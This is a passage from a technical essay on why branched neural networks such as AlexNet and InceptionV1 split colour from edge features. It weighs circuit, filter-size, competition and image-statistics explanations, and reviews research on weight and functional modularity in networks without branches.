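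The advantage depends on how weak the links between the groups are. If they were 0.7 instead of 0.1, a split by kind would lose 47 per cent and the same mixed split would still lose 50. The best split would be the same, but there would be much less reason to expect training to find it every time. The third premise therefore has to mean that the groups are clearly separate, not just that some split is slightly better than the rest.

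Zha, He and colleagues (2001), in *Bipartite Graph Partitioning and Data Clustering*, used the same measure of lost weight to sort documents and the words in them into topics. They noted that minimising the loss alone tends to produce very unequal groups, since it costs little to cut off a few weakly connected items. They therefore minimised

c/T₁ + c/T₂

where c is the lost weight and T₁ and T₂ are the total weights attached to each side, added up over both layers. In the example, a split by kind scores 0.8/7.6 + 0.8/6.8 = 0.22, and the mixed split scores 3.6/7.2 + 3.6/7.2 = 1.

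The amount of weight a split removes only roughly predicts how much performance the network loses. A small weight can matter a lot if its input neuron has large activations, and a network trained with the split in place can learn other ways to do the same computation.

### How to find the groups

With four features in each layer, you can check every split by hand. With dozens of neurons there are far too many, so researchers look for the groups with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a strength s (its singular value), a score u for every neuron in the first layer, and a score v for every neuron in the second. These lists of scores are the singular vectors. The pattern's contribution to the weight between neuron i and neuron j is

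s × uᵢ × vⱼ

and the patterns come in order of strength.

In the example, the first pattern has strength 1.82 and gives the edge features a score of 0.60 and the colour features a score of 0.37, in both layers. The second has strength 1.38, with scores of 0.37 for edges and −0.60 for colour. The other two have a strength of only 0.1 each. The first two patterns together reproduce the average weight in each part of the matrix:

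| Link | First pattern | Second pattern | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge to edge-based | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Colour to colour-based | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Between the two kinds | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.10 |

The first pattern mostly reflects how strongly each neuron connects overall. The groups appear in the second pattern, where neurons that detect edges have positive scores and those that detect colour have negative scores.

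The first pattern in a table of absolute weights can't separate two groups by sign unless you first centre the table by subtracting an average. *What Is the Perron–Frobenius Theorem* (2021) explains that the leading eigenvector of a matrix with only positive entries can be taken to have only positive entries itself. The first singular vectors of a matrix W are the leading eigenvectors of WWᵀ and WᵀW, whose entries are all positive if W's are. If you subtract each column's average from the example, the first pattern gives the first-layer edge features a score of 0.5 and the colour features a score of −0.5.

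But centring can make first-layer features look grouped when they are not. In a different table, each colour feature might have a weight of 0.9 to all four later features, and each edge feature a weight of 0.3. This network has no groups, because both kinds of feature feed the same neurons. After centring, however, the first-layer scores are again 0.5 for one kind and −0.5 for the other. The second-layer scores distinguish this network from one with groups, because all four are equal.

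Zha and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each weight by the square root of the product of its row and column totals, which removes differences in overall strength. They then used the second pair of singular vectors. Dhillon (2001) used much the same method in *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*. Finding the best split is impractical for large tables, but the singular vectors give the solution to an easier version, in which each item can have any score instead of belonging to one of two sides. After this scaling, the first singular value is always 1. The second is 0.78 in the example with groups and zero in the example without them.

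### Colour and frequency in InceptionV1

The first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 have no branches, so they can show whether the groups exist without branching. The second layer uses 1×1 filters, so each pair of neurons has just one weight. Voss and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the absolute values of these weights. They report that the first singular vector separates colour from black and white. Edge detectors were far from colour detectors, which they interpret as a sign that the two kinds connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second vector seemed to correspond to frequency.

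The analysis covered two versions of the network, one trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. In both, the main division was by colour and the second by frequency. AlexNet's halves match the main division in an unbranched network, as you would expect if branches settle along divisions that the weights would contain anyway.

"Branch Specialization" doesn't state whether the weights were centred. It describes a decomposition of their absolute values, which suggests that they weren't, but the author contributions note refers to "weight PCA experiments", and principal component analysis (PCA) normally includes centring. The diagram numbers the colour vector 0 and the frequency vector 1, so no earlier vector seems to have been discarded.

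If they didn't centre the weights, colour can differ from black and white only in the size of the scores. A difference in size can still reflect real groups. If the weak links in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the first vector would give edges a score of 0.70 and colour a score of only 0.07. But a difference in size could also just mean that one kind of neuron has larger weights. If they did centre the weights, a separation in the first layer alone would be open to the same doubt, and they don't mention any scaling that would remove it.

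The article doesn't give the singular values, which would show how far the first vector, by definition the largest factor, is ahead of the others. The diagram's labels, "color?" and "frequency?", both have question marks. The result is encouraging for the third premise, but it is clearer evidence that colour is related to the pattern of weights than that the links between the groups are weak.

### Four branches

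The second factor led the authors to a further prediction. If a layer had more than two branches, they expected it to divide by frequency as well as colour. They built a small network whose first layer has four branches and whose later layers roughly follow InceptionV1, and trained it on ImageNet. They describe the four branches as follows:

- high-frequency, black and white
- medium-frequency, mostly black and white
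- medium-frequency, colour
- low-frequency, colour

This is good evidence because the weights of one network suggested what would happen in another. A prediction of a four-way split can fail in many more ways than a prediction of a two-way split, and frequency didn't have to be the next division. It also agrees with Tamura's AlexNet with three branches, where the edge detectors split into a finer and a coarser group. The paper that makes the prediction is suitably cautious, saying only that it "seems like it may be true". It describes a single network and gives no measurements.

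Splitting the layer by colour and then splitting each half by frequency would produce this pattern. Zha and colleagues similarly find further groups by applying their method again to each side of a split. But the four branches include no high-frequency colour branch and no low-frequency black-and-white one, so colour and frequency are not independent here.

The features could instead lie along a single scale, from fine black-and-white stripes to coarse colour blobs, with each branch covering one stretch of it. Links between features would then weaken gradually with distance along the scale, with no clear gap dividing the features into groups. Similar features would still group together, and the order of the branches would return after retraining, but the boundaries between them could move. The four-branch network fits this explanation about as well as it fits separate groups.

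### Five predictions

The circuits explanation leads to five predictions. The authors proposed the first two and reported the fourth as an observation. The third and fifth are inferences from the premises.

1. **Branches follow the weak links of an unbranched network (the authors').** If you train the same design with and without branches, the split in the first should match the weakest links in the second. So far, the comparison is between the halves of AlexNet and the weights of InceptionV1, which are different designs, and it shows only that both divisions involve colour.

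2. **More branches reveal the next division (the authors').** The four-branch network supports this. The prediction applies only as long as the weights contain another division. In the example with edges and colour, the remaining patterns are so weak that a further split would cut through strong links wherever it fell, so there would be little reason to expect the same one each time.

3. **Strongly connected features share a branch at every depth (inferred).** This is about connection, not resemblance. Two features that look alike but feed different neurons could separate, while two that look different but feed the same neurons should stay together. The boundary, eye and fur detectors in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b fit this, since many of them share components with curves. The many features that Gorton found spread across branches fit it less well, unless their connections are spread out too.

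The prediction applies only where the design removes links. Bozoukov extended the feedback loop from one block of InceptionV1 to the next, but the explanation doesn't require circuits to stay in the 5×5 branches across blocks. A feature's components can come from a different branch of the previous block without any link being lost.

4. **The division recurs across seeds, architectures and datasets (the authors').** They had already seen the colour division return when they proposed the explanation, so those cases can't count as a test of it. New ones can. The prediction is also only as strong as the first two premises, and if networks form somewhat different features or links, some exceptions are to be expected, such as the four among Tamura's 16 networks.

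5. **The division changes when the features or their links change (inferred).** A network trained only on black-and-white photographs can't learn to distinguish colours, so its two branches should divide by frequency instead, if that is still the strongest remaining factor. More generally, a change to the training data or the task that weakens the links inside a group should make the group less likely to stay together. If the links changed a great deal and the features still divided in the same way, the weights would not be what determines the division.

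## Could something else produce the same division?

Related features could end up in one branch even if the connections between them played no part. If the branches have filters of different sizes, each feature might form where the filters suit it. Competition during training might also divide the work between branches, whatever the features are. The division could also come from the training photographs, if colour and brightness vary separately in them.

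### Filter size

A curve detector has to compare points along an arc, so it may work better in a branch with wide filters. That could explain why all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, since each would work best there individually.

Differences in filter size can't be the general explanation. AlexNet's two halves have filters of the same size, as do the branches in Tamura's versions, and colour still separated from edges. In InceptionV1, however, the paths differ in filter size, number of neurons and depth. Depth alone can affect which path learns a feature. When Kim and Lee simulated pathways of unequal depth, the shallower one learned faster and ended up with most of the feature, until large training steps moved part of it into the deeper one.

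In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues raise the possibility that filter size alone explains the division, and argue against it by comparing two neighbouring layers. Mixed3a and mixed3b work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features, but the 5×5 branch specialises in colour in mixed3a and in curves in mixed3b. If only filter size mattered, they argue, there should be curves in the mixed3a branch and colour in the mixed3b branch.

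The reply is good because mixed3a must contain the cruder curve detectors that feed those in mixed3b, but it refutes only the claim that filter size alone explains the division. A crude curve detector may need only a short arc, which fits in a 3×3 filter. The 32 neurons with wide filters in mixed3a may also go to the features that gain most from the width, which may differ in the next layer. This weaker version of the filter-size explanation fits almost any arrangement, so it's hard to test unless someone measures how much each feature gains from a wide filter.

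Bozoukov's results for the later layers, however, favour filter size as the explanation. Animal features appeared in the 5×5 branches of four successive layers, mixed4b to mixed4e, which you would expect if wide filters suit animals but which the circuits explanation doesn't predict.

The evidence is weak because it lacks a comparison with chance, and filter size doesn't explain all of the division. Bozoukov notes that mixed4b and mixed4c seem to detect very similar features, and suggests that the network does something like copying them from one layer to the next. But copying a feature at the same position requires only a 1×1 filter.

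A much smaller experiment gives clearer evidence. In *What Matters In Branch Specialization?*, Li and Deza (2021) trained small networks on Gabor images, which are patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. Each network had to report the angle of the stripes and the image's average "colour", which here means overall brightness because the images had only one channel.

One branch was convolutional, with 3×3 filters in its first two layers. The other was fully connected, so each first-layer neuron took input from the whole image. Li and Deza expected the convolutional branch to suit the angle task, which depends on local edges, and the fully connected branch to suit the brightness task, which only requires an average.

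The tasks divided as predicted in all ten runs. The division was measured by setting one branch's output to zero and testing the other alone. The mean squared error on the angle task was 0.0074 for both the whole network and the convolutional branch alone. For the fully connected branch alone it was 0.3367, the same as with neither branch, when the network gives one fixed answer for every image. If the two branches had been equally suitable, the chance of the angle task going to the predicted branch in all ten runs would have been about 1 in 1,000.

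Changing how much each task counted in training did not change the division. A network trained on only one task used only one branch.

Differences in the branches' suitability can evidently determine the division, at least when the branches are this different. The convolutional branch had about 266,000 weights and the fully connected one 89,000, and they process an image in quite different ways. The 3×3 and 5×5 paths in InceptionV1 are much more alike, so the effect there could be a lot smaller.

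### How branches compete

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, removed differences in design altogether. Their networks have M identical branches, which differ only in their random starting weights. Branch k takes the input x and produces an output vₖ(x), and the network adds these up:

f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x)

A weight w in branch k affects the error L only through vₖ, and vₖ affects it only through the sum f. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is therefore a product of two terms:

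∂L/∂w = (∂vₖ/∂w) × (∂L/∂f)

The first term, which Brokman and Gilboa call distributive, measures how much the weight changes its own branch's output. The second, which they call collaborative, measures how much the total output f affects the error, and it is the same for every branch. If the error is half the squared difference between f and the correct answer y, the collaborative term is f − y.

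This explains why a branch stops learning what another has already solved. Suppose the correct output for a picture of a horse is 1, and one branch already produces 1 while the others produce 0. Then f − y = 0, so the gradient from that picture is zero for every weight in every branch, and the other branches learn nothing from it. They still receive gradients from the pictures that the network gets wrong, and learn from those.

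The shared term doesn't explain why one branch should produce the whole output, though. Two branches that each produce 0.5 also add up to 1, and their gradients are zero. The outcome depends on how unequally the branches grow before the error reaches zero. In a chain of three or more weights, a small early lead grows, as in the feedback loop.

Unequal starting weights can have the same effect in a shorter chain. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed a linear network with two hidden neurons and treated each neuron as a pathway. For suitably scaled inputs, a pathway's learning speed depends on

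k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the pattern in the data and λ is the pathway's squared output weight minus the sum of its squared input weights. In this model λ stays constant throughout training, so a pathway that starts with a larger imbalance keeps its advantage. If s = 1, for example, raising λ from 0 to 3 raises k from 2 to about 3.6. If the faster pathway finishes before the slower one has really begun, it does all the work. If their imbalances are similar, both learn part of the pattern.

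Competition can therefore lead to a clean division or to sharing, depending on details of the starting weights unrelated to colour or curves.

Brokman and Gilboa also argue that the branches become independent of one another by the end of training. A trained network rarely fits its data perfectly, so the shared term is not zero for most inputs. They reason that if training has settled anyway, the branch-specific term must be close to zero for most combinations of weight and input. Changing one branch would then hardly alter the gradients in the others. To check this, they measured how changing one first-layer weight in a trained network affected the gradients for the others, and found that the effects were almost entirely within branches.

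The measurement is more convincing than the argument. The argument depends on the gradient vanishing for each input separately, but training can also converge when the gradients from different inputs cancel out. Brokman and Gilboa call the main step a conjecture.

### Silent branches

They first tried branches with a single neuron each, on problems with only four training examples. They counted a branch as active if the size of its response was at least 10 per cent of the largest branch's. As they added branches, the number of active ones stayed almost constant, so the number of silent ones grew. One network with 20 branches had three active ones.

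The larger experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The network had 16 branches, each a slimmed-down copy of the standard image network ResNet18, with about 80,000 weights. After training, some branches specialised in particular classes and others contributed almost nothing to any answer. Branches also specialised in types of picture that spanned several classes. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, while another was most confident about pictures of the whole animal. Brokman and Gilboa also trained versions with between 2 and 32 branches, and conclude that the number of active branches can be almost constant once the network has enough branches.

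Competition between branches predicts silent branches, because the active ones may already have solved the task. Neither filter size nor the circuits explanation predicts them. If adding a branch doesn't reveal the next division as predicted, that could mean the network didn't need the extra branch.

It's not clear how far this carries over to AlexNet. The derivation applies if you count the weights that join the two halves as the last step of each half. The shared term is then the error signal at the joining layer, which also depends on the layers after it. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, Brokman and Gilboa limited the network's outputs to between −1 and 1 and set the targets at those two values, so the error on a picture could reach exactly zero. An ordinary classifier has a little error even on pictures it gets right, so its other branches still get some gradient from them. AlexNet also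 has only two halves, and Tamura's deletions showed that neither branch of a similar network was idle.

In a third experiment, nine-branch networks generated pictures of faces and animals. Different branches produced highlights, diffuse light, overall hue and texture for faces, and fur, whiskers and eyes for animals. These divisions are easy to interpret. However, in the main version, a trained preprocessing step gave each branch a different level of detail from the image, so the branches were no longer interchangeable. Without that step, the divisions were similar but of lower quality.

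Brokman and Gilboa show that branches divide the work, but they don't report whether the same division returns after retraining. Competition alone gives no reason to expect it to. If the branches are identical and their starting weights are random, competition predicts that some division will appear, but not which features will be in each branch.

Training branches together doesn't always produce a clear division, either. *ParVL* (2026) describes a model with four parallel image branches and four parallel language branches. Its developers tested each of the 16 possible pairs separately. On general questions, the average scores of the language branches ranged from 38.0 to 39.4, and those of the image branches from 38.6 to 39.1. They interpret the differences as peculiar to one trained model rather than as stable specialisation. The branches hadn't divided the questions between them, though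 they could still have learned different features.

### When identical branches divide two tasks

Li and Deza also trained networks with two identical convolutional branches. The tasks this time were the angle and size of the stripes, which are more alike than angle and brightness. Over five runs, the tasks consistently went to different branches, although both branches were occasionally used for the angle task.

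If each task had landed in a branch at random, the two tasks would have separated in all five runs about one time in 32. Their separation is therefore only weak evidence that learning one task in a branch made the other less likely to be learned there. If it did, the reason may be each branch's limited capacity, which the linear model of Shi and colleagues leaves out.

They then trained on one task at a time and switched between them at regular intervals. To stop the network from forgetting the previous task, they used a method that slows changes to the weights that matter most for it. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* gives these mean squared errors on the angle task:

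| Branches and training | Whole network | More useful branch alone | Other branch alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, both tasks at once | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.3367 | 0.3367 |
| Identical branches, both tasks at once | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
| Identical branches, switching every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Identical branches, switching every ten epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

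When the tasks switched every epoch (one pass through the training images), only one branch contributed to processing angles. When they switched every ten epochs, both branches contributed, although one still contributed more. Switching every 20 epochs didn't weaken the division any further.

The last two rows had the same images, tasks and design, so the order of training must have changed the division. This is hard to explain by only comparing finished networks to see which split loses least. Including the feedback loop makes it easier to explain, since the loop depends on what the network is learning at each moment.

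However, switching every ten epochs also made the networks much worse at the task, with an error about 13 times as high as when they switched every epoch. The division may be weaker partly because these networks never learned to measure angles properly. The protective method probably didn't weaken the division, because the networks that switched every epoch also used it and divided cleanly.

These networks also had two separate tasks. AlexNet has only one, naming the object, and its colour and edge features both help with it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how tasks divide than about how features do.

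### Colour and brightness in photographs

Competition can produce a consistent division only if something in the training favours one division over the others. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, found that separate modules in small artificial networks do not guarantee specialisation. Specialisation emerged only when features of the network's inputs were meaningfully separable.

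Colour and brightness may be separable because of how photographs vary. Each position in a photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, which usually rise and fall together because a brighter spot tends to be brighter in all three. If each value has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, then the variance of brightness, the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, is 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8. The difference between red and green, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and is uncorrelated with brightness.

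A filter with equal weights for the three colours responds only to brightness, while one whose three weights add up to zero at each position does not respond to grey images and picks up only colour. AlexNet's two halves contain filters close to these two kinds.

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, describe earlier work that supports the same conclusion. Researchers applied independent component analysis, which looks for components that vary as independently as possible, to natural images. The analysis had no branches, but the images alone were enough to produce edge filters for three contrasts: dark against light, yellow against blue, and red against green.

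A network doesn't have to use separate neurons for colour and brightness just because they can vary separately. At the edge of a red apple against green leaves, the two usually change together, and one neuron could detect both.

### Do edge filters need natural images?

The usual explanation for edge filters is that natural images are full of contours at many angles and scales. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that convolution itself is enough. An oriented bandpass filter is a striped filter that responds to one angle and a limited range of stripe widths. If you convolve a wave with any filter h, you get the same wave back, multiplied by a constant:

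h ∗ e^(iux) = H(u) e^(iux)

Here ∗ is convolution, u is the wave's frequency, and H(u) is the constant for that frequency. Mathematicians call these waves the eigenfunctions of convolution. They extend across the whole image, whereas a network's filters cover small patches. If you make a wave fade with distance from a centre point, you get a patch of stripes much like AlexNet's edge filters.

Hadji and Wildes conclude that convolutional networks should learn oriented filters at every layer, whatever images they receive. They fitted a striped function to the filters of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16, and report a good fit at all layers. They also cite a 1986 study in which a network formed oriented filters from random noise.

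Waves are a mathematically convenient way to describe what convolution does, but that doesn't show that training has to find them. The fits are also weaker evidence in later layers. VGG16's filters have only nine weights in each 3×3 grid, so a function with several adjustable numbers could fit many of them fairly well.

Even if Hadji and Wildes are right, their argument explains at most one side of AlexNet's division. It can't explain why colour separates from edges. Convolution combines values from different positions, and the argument doesn't cover how a filter should combine red, green and blue.

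### What a bottleneck does to colour

Harris and colleagues tested the effects of images and architecture directly, using 2,490 trained networks. In their design, all information about the image must pass through a bottleneck layer of one to 32 neurons. They called a neuron colour-opponent if some hues raised its activation above its response to a black image and others lowered it below. They defined spatial opponency similarly, using stripes at different angles, widths and positions.

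When the bottleneck was narrow, nearly all its neurons became both colour-opponent and spatially opponent, while most neurons in the next layer became neither. Architecture can therefore determine where a kind of feature forms, even without branches. However, the kinds of neuron here separated between layers rather than within one.

Changing the images had equally clear effects:

- With the red, green and blue channels shuffled at random for each image, most colour opponency disappeared and spatial opponency remained.
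- With every hue rotated by 90 degrees, neurons that would have preferred orange-red preferred green instead.
- With photographs of house numbers, spatial opponency was common but colour opponency was much weaker.

The shuffled images are the most informative. Each image kept all its colour differences, but a given channel no longer represented the same colour from one image to the next. The network needs colour to be consistent across images, so the statistics of the whole collection matter.

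The results on house numbers suggest that the task matters too. The images are colour photographs, and the largest networks recognised the digits with more than 90 per cent accuracy, so those networks had learned the task. Harris and colleagues think colour is not very useful for reading digits. Networks seem to learn colour features when colour varies reliably and helps with the task.

In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, most colour-opponent neurons were also spatially opponent, which counts against the idea that image statistics force networks to process colour and edges in separate neurons. This overlap wasn't limited to networks with the narrowest bottlenecks, which have little room to separate the two. The measure may exaggerate the overlap, because Harris and colleagues allowed no margin, so an edge-detecting neuron that reacts very slightly to hue could count as both.

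### Rivals and causes

These explanations make different predictions about what happens if you train the same network several times:

| Explanation | Identical branches | Branches with different filters |
|---|---|---|
| Filter size alone | No consistent division | The same features in the same branch |
| Competition alone | Some division, which varies between runs | More features in the branches that learn faster |
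| Image statistics | The same division, with either kind of feature in either branch | The same groups, possibly in different branches |
| Circuits | The same division, with either kind of feature in either branch | The same groups, possibly in different branches |

Filter size is a rival explanation, but only for networks like InceptionV1. It could explain the grouping of curves in mixed3b without the weights between features, and Voss and colleagues' reply doesn't rule that out. The evidence from InceptionV1 therefore supports the circuits explanation less than its tiny probabilities suggest. This objection doesn't apply to the colour division in AlexNet. Filter size and circuits could also both contribute, with the weights keeping the curves together and filter size determining which branch they go to.

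Competition is better understood as part of the circuits explanation, because the feedback loop depends on competition. Competition alone can't explain why colour separated from edges in 12 of Tamura's 16 networks, since it doesn't favour that division over any other.

Competition may even help keep connected features together. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analysed linear networks in which gates switch pathways on for some inputs and off for others. With M kinds of input and M kinds of output, a network has M² routes. A pathway that shares nothing learns from only one route, but when the routes share their layers, the input and output layers each learn from M routes, so they learn faster and come to dominate. By analogy, a line detector that feeds several curve detectors in its branch would receive gradients through all of them, so it would grow faster than in a branch with only one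 curve detector. This extrapolates from a simple model, but it would connect the competition to the weights.

Image statistics probably help cause the circuits. Training sets the weights in response to the images and the task, so if colour and brightness vary separately, the network may well learn separate features for them, with only weak links between the two groups. The split between branches would then fall at those weak links. In that case both explanations are true, and the circuit explanation describes how the statistics take effect, which is why the table lists the same predictions for both.

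The two explanations make different predictions only where the statistics and the links disagree. For example, lines at two different angles may vary almost independently from one image patch to another, but a curve detector needs input from both line detectors. The line detectors could easily end up in different branches if only independent variation determines the division, but they should share a branch if the links determine it. In Tamura's two-branch networks, edge filters of many angles shared a branch, which slightly supports the explanation based on links. The evidence would be stronger if someone had measured both the correlations between those filters and the weights that connect them to the next layer.

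## Do networks without branches already contain the groups?

If branches only expose groups that the weights would contain anyway, networks without branches should contain the same groups. So far, the evidence for this is the singular value analysis of InceptionV1's first two layers, which connected colour with the pattern of weights but did not establish how weak the links between the groups were. Several teams have looked for groups in ordinary networks, mostly for reasons unrelated to branches.

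Researchers have looked for two kinds of modularity in networks without branches. A network has weight modularity if its neurons divide into groups with strong weights inside each group and weak weights between groups. It has functional modularity if damaging one part impairs one function but not another. The circuits explanation depends on weight modularity, but most of the recent evidence concerns functional modularity.

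### One kind of modularity without the other

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, two hidden neurons, x and y, and two outputs, P and Q. In task 1, a is a positive number, b is zero, and P has to equal a. In task 2, b is positive, a is zero, and Q has to equal b. These weights solve both tasks:

x = ReLU(a − b)  y = ReLU(b − a)

P = x + y  Q = x + y

All eight weights have a size of 1, and separating a, x and P from b, y and Q would remove half of the total weight, so the network has no groups in its weights. But only x is active in task 1, and only y in task 2. If you delete x, the network fails at task 1 but still does task 2 perfectly, and deleting y does the reverse. The network therefore has functional modularity without weight modularity. Setting all four weights between the two groups to zero wouldn't affect either task, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to whether a task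 needs it.

Now suppose that the neurons are x = a and y = b, and that the tasks are to report a + b and a − b. No weights connect the two halves before the output, so the network is perfectly modular up to that point. But each task depends on both neurons, so deleting either one ruins both tasks.

AlexNet is more like this second network, because its colour and edge features help to classify the same objects. Tamura's deletions showed that a similar network needed both branches. The circuits explanation could therefore be true of a network with little functional modularity, and functional modularity alone would not confirm that explanation.

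### Clustering the weights

The direct approach is to treat the network as a graph and look for clusters, with neurons as points and weight sizes as link strengths. Daniel Filan and colleagues did this for small networks in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and found that training and pruning (removing weak weights) made the networks more modular than random ones.

Their measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a division into k groups it is

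n-cut = c₁/T₁ + c₂/T₂ + … + c_k/T_k

where cᵢ is the total weight of the links that leave group i, and Tᵢ is the total weight attached to the neurons in it. With two groups, this is the formula that Zha and colleagues used to sort documents and words. A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used spectral clustering to look for 12 groups. This method does for a whole network what the singular vectors do for a single table of weights. If the groups had no links between them, the n-cut would be 0. If they were equally large and the links fell evenly across the network, 11/12 of each group's weight would lead out of it, and the n-cut would be 12 × 11/12 = 11.

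An n-cut is hard to interpret without a comparison. Neurons connect only to the layers next to their own, so a division that keeps neighbouring layers together can have a fairly low n-cut even if the weights are random. A network with few remaining weights is also easier to cut. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network the same way. The shuffles keep the layers and the sizes of the weights, so a lower n-cut in the trained network must come from how training arranged the weights.

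They trained a version of the image network VGG on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, using pruning and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They found that the trained network was reliably more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffles. If it were no different from its shuffles, it would be more clusterable than all 50 about one time in 51.

This is evidence of structure in the weights, but a network can beat its shuffles without having clear groups. If the shuffles scored about 10.5 and the trained network scored 10, the network would beat all of them, yet on average 83 per cent of each group's weight would still lead out of the group. A network whose features lie along a continuous scale, as those of the four-branch network might, would also beat its shuffles. Dividing the scale into groups cuts only the links near each boundary, whereas shuffling spreads the links across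 the whole scale, so more of them are cut.

In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) also used spectral clustering, but they describe the clusters in ordinary trained networks as "highly enmeshed". This is consistent with the VGG result, because a network can be more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself and still have many links between its clusters.

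### Do clusters have separate functions?

Clusters would be more useful for understanding a network if each did something different. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Casper, Hod and colleagues, proposes methods to measure this property, which it calls local specialisation, where distinct, highly connected groups of neurons perform subtasks.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether weight modularity leads to functional modularity by training networks with a penalty on links between clusters. The resulting networks had smaller circuits, but their clusters were no more specialised by task. The penalty produced weight modularity without much functional modularity, as in the second small network. Béna and Goodman had reached a similar conclusion for networks with separate modules.

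*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) applied the same kind of penalty to a classifier that sorts photographs into 100 classes. The study divided a layer into four groups of neurons and recorded which group responded most strongly to each photograph. It then used mutual information to measure how well that group indicated the photograph's class. With four groups, mutual information can range from 0 to about 1.39. It was 0.036 in an ordinary network and 0.049 in one trained to cluster its weights, so clustering made almost no difference.

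Researchers can also search by function from the start. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber kept a trained network's weights fixed and trained a mask over them, a set of switches that keeps only the weights needed for one function. Comparing the masks for two functions then shows which weights they share. In the paper's experiments, common networks did not reuse the same group of weights for a function that was needed more than once. A mask can find a function's weights even when they are scattered over the whole network, where clustering would miss them, but it doesn't measure how strongly those weights connect to the rest.

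### Groups of directions

Both methods assume that the groups consist of whole neurons or individual weights. The network with sum and difference directions had two separate circuits even though every neuron connected to every other, so a search for groups of neurons can miss groups of directions.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three kinds of functional modularity, each less strict than the one before:

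- **Unit-level:** two functions use separate sets of neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** they use separate sets of directions after a rotation of the activation space.
- **Linear:** they use separate sets of directions after a general invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, so that the directions need not be at right angles.

For each pair of tasks, they trained a map that gives each task its own set of coordinates, with enough information to perform that task, and puts everything else in a remainder. They then set one task's coordinates to zero while the network was running and measured how much accuracy fell on both tasks. Their double-dissociation index is

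min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), or 0 if this is negative

where s₁ and s₂ are the losses on the intended tasks, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the tasks that should have been spared.

In one experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one or the other. Before any coordinates were removed, they were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both tasks. Removing the motion coordinates reduced accuracy to 50.8 per cent for motion and 83.6 per cent for colour. Removing the colour coordinates reduced it to 84.6 per cent for motion and 55.8 per cent for colour. The intended losses were 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended losses were 3.6 and 2.6. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. The index was near zero for individual neurons and for rotated coordinates,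 so only the general linear map separated the tasks.

The main experiment used networks that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with nothing obvious in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained some networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others with tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

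| How they separated the tasks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even the best assignment of neurons found by search reached only 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded from looking at neurons that such networks lacked modular structure.

A search with more freedom will find separations more easily, so the rise from 0.00 to 0.47 could be partly an effect of the method. The procedure also favours flexible maps, because it starts each search from the result of a more restricted one and keeps whichever version scores best on an approximate measure of dissociation. In addition, 0.47 matches the highest value across all the settings tried for the linear map.

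Saha and colleagues compared their learned maps with two controls in the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The shuffled answers are the better control because they repeat the whole search. As a control in the networks with 11 tasks, they tested pairs of tasks that should share their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best index for such pairs was 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh.

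The controls make it unlikely that the method would separate every pair of tasks it is given, but they don't show that the network keeps the tasks completely apart. In the motion and colour networks, removing the remainder reduced performance on both tasks to about 72 per cent, so part of the computation was shared or redundant.

Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks. In the image classifier Swin Base, they looked for separate directions for a picture's content and its artistic style. A picture's nearest neighbours in the style coordinates shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content coordinates. The ratio was 7.2 after a rotation and only 1.1 when they separated the neurons themselves. In the ResNet family, the separation was weak with every kind of map. They did not ablate anything in the image networks, so these results show where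 the information is but not whether the network uses it separately.

An ordinary network might contain a division between two sets of directions that clustering its neurons would miss. A branched network could then place the two sets in different branches. Testing this would require measuring the weights between the sets, but Saha and colleagues measured only what fails after damage. The measurement would need care after a general linear map, because rescaling the coordinates can make a weight look small without changing what the network computes.

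### Four kinds of task in language models

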